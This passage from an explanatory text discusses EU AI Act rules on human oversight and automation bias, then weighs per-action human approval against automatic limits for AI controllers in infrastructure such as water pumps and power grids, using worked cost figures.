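The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain the two main articles:

- Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.
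- Article 26 requires deployers to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 also calls for overseers to be able to spot anomalies and to override or stop the system. If a water company bought a pump controller, the vendor would have to provide a way to stop it, and the company would have to make sure that someone on shift knew how to stop it and was allowed to. The operator at Marshall was already free to stop the line but deferred to others, so a stop button would not have helped him. The support mentioned in Article 26 is more relevant to his problem.

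Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that awareness of automation bias doesn't address many of its causes, such as tiredness, workload, difficult tasks and the way an organisation holds people accountable. The deployer controls most of these causes, but the Act places the explicit duty about automation bias on the provider. A provider could try to satisfy that duty with a paragraph in the manual, which wouldn't make operators any less tired.

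Vigilance research only indirectly supports the criticism. Urging Mackworth's observers to be attentive did not help, but they were watching a clock hand, which is a different task from judging a program's advice.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce automation bias, and that deployers should share responsibility for the causes they control. They also want future technical standards to refer to the latest research. They admit that the research is still uncertain and that strong measures can go too far. An operator who has learned to distrust every recommendation will reject good ones, which on a power grid could cause an avoidable overload.

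Enforcement would also be difficult, because one bad decision rarely proves bias. An operator who catches 90 percent of wrong recommendations will still accept one in ten. The chance of the same operator accepting three out of four through bad luck is only about one in 270. Even then, the operator may have lacked the information needed to spot the errors. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine working conditions and the time stamps of decisions. Time stamps could show, for example, that an operator approved 50 switching plans in two seconds each, too quickly to have read them.

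Another problem for human oversight is that the right answer is often unclear. In hiring, for example, people disagree about what is fair. Infrastructure is easier to judge because a second gauge can show whether the pressure was 60 or 63 bar, but somebody has to read that gauge before the pressure changes.

### Approve each action, or set limits and review?

The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of plant equipment unless a person is in the loop. The case for human approval is strongest when actions are few, important and slow. A person may know something missing from the program's data, such as that a crew is working on a line today. The system doesn't act until that person approves, and making the decision keeps them in practice.

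The case against it is that approval takes time, and that people who approve too much stop checking. Approving a single action is worthwhile if

p × c × H > cost of checking + cost of waiting

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the chance that the person catches the error, and H is the harm it would do. Suppose an engineer's time costs €60 an hour and waiting costs nothing.

| | Day-ahead switching plan | One pump adjustment |
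|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is wrong (p) | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of catching the error (c) | 50% | 50% |
| Harm if it goes ahead (H) | €100,000 | €1,000 |
| Expected saving from approval | €1,000 | €0.05 |
| Cost of checking | €15 (15 minutes) | €0.50 (30 seconds) |

Approval is well worth requiring for the plan but not for the pump. Approving our controller's 10,000 adjustments a day would also take 83 hours, and c won't stay at 50 percent for someone who approves hundreds of adjustments a shift when nearly all of them are correct.

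Engineers could instead set automatic limits. The controller could move the pump between 70 and 90 percent of full speed, by no more than two percentage points a minute, and would have to alert the operator before exceeding either limit. People would review the log afterwards. These limits work however fast the controller acts and don't depend on anyone watching at the time.

Limits don't catch drift that stays within them. When our pressure sensor reads 3 bar low, the pump speed rises only from 80 to 82 percent, so a speed limit would not catch the error, but a 62 bar limit on a second gauge would. If the error grows evenly to 3 bar over six weeks, the true pressure reaches 62 bar after four weeks. The log review might find the problem earlier, but only if the reviewer looks at the trend in pump speed.

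Someone also has to set the limits correctly. Amazon says the December outage happened because someone had misconfigured the access controls that should have prevented the change. A second person now reviews access to live systems, which combines limits with human approval. Human approval suits changes to the limits much better than the thousands of actions within them, because those changes are usually rare and can wait an hour.

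Limits can also produce a rush of requests like the one in San Francisco. Suppose one operator watches 40 pumping stations and a storm pushes 12 of them outside their limits at once. If the operator spends five minutes on each, the last station waits 55 minutes. RAND warns that AI may make erratic decisions in emergencies that its training data didn't cover well, which is when many controllers are likely to reach their limits together. Designers therefore have to decide what a controller should do while it waits for an answer. A pump can often slow down safely, but a robotaxi that stops in a junction may block an ambulance.
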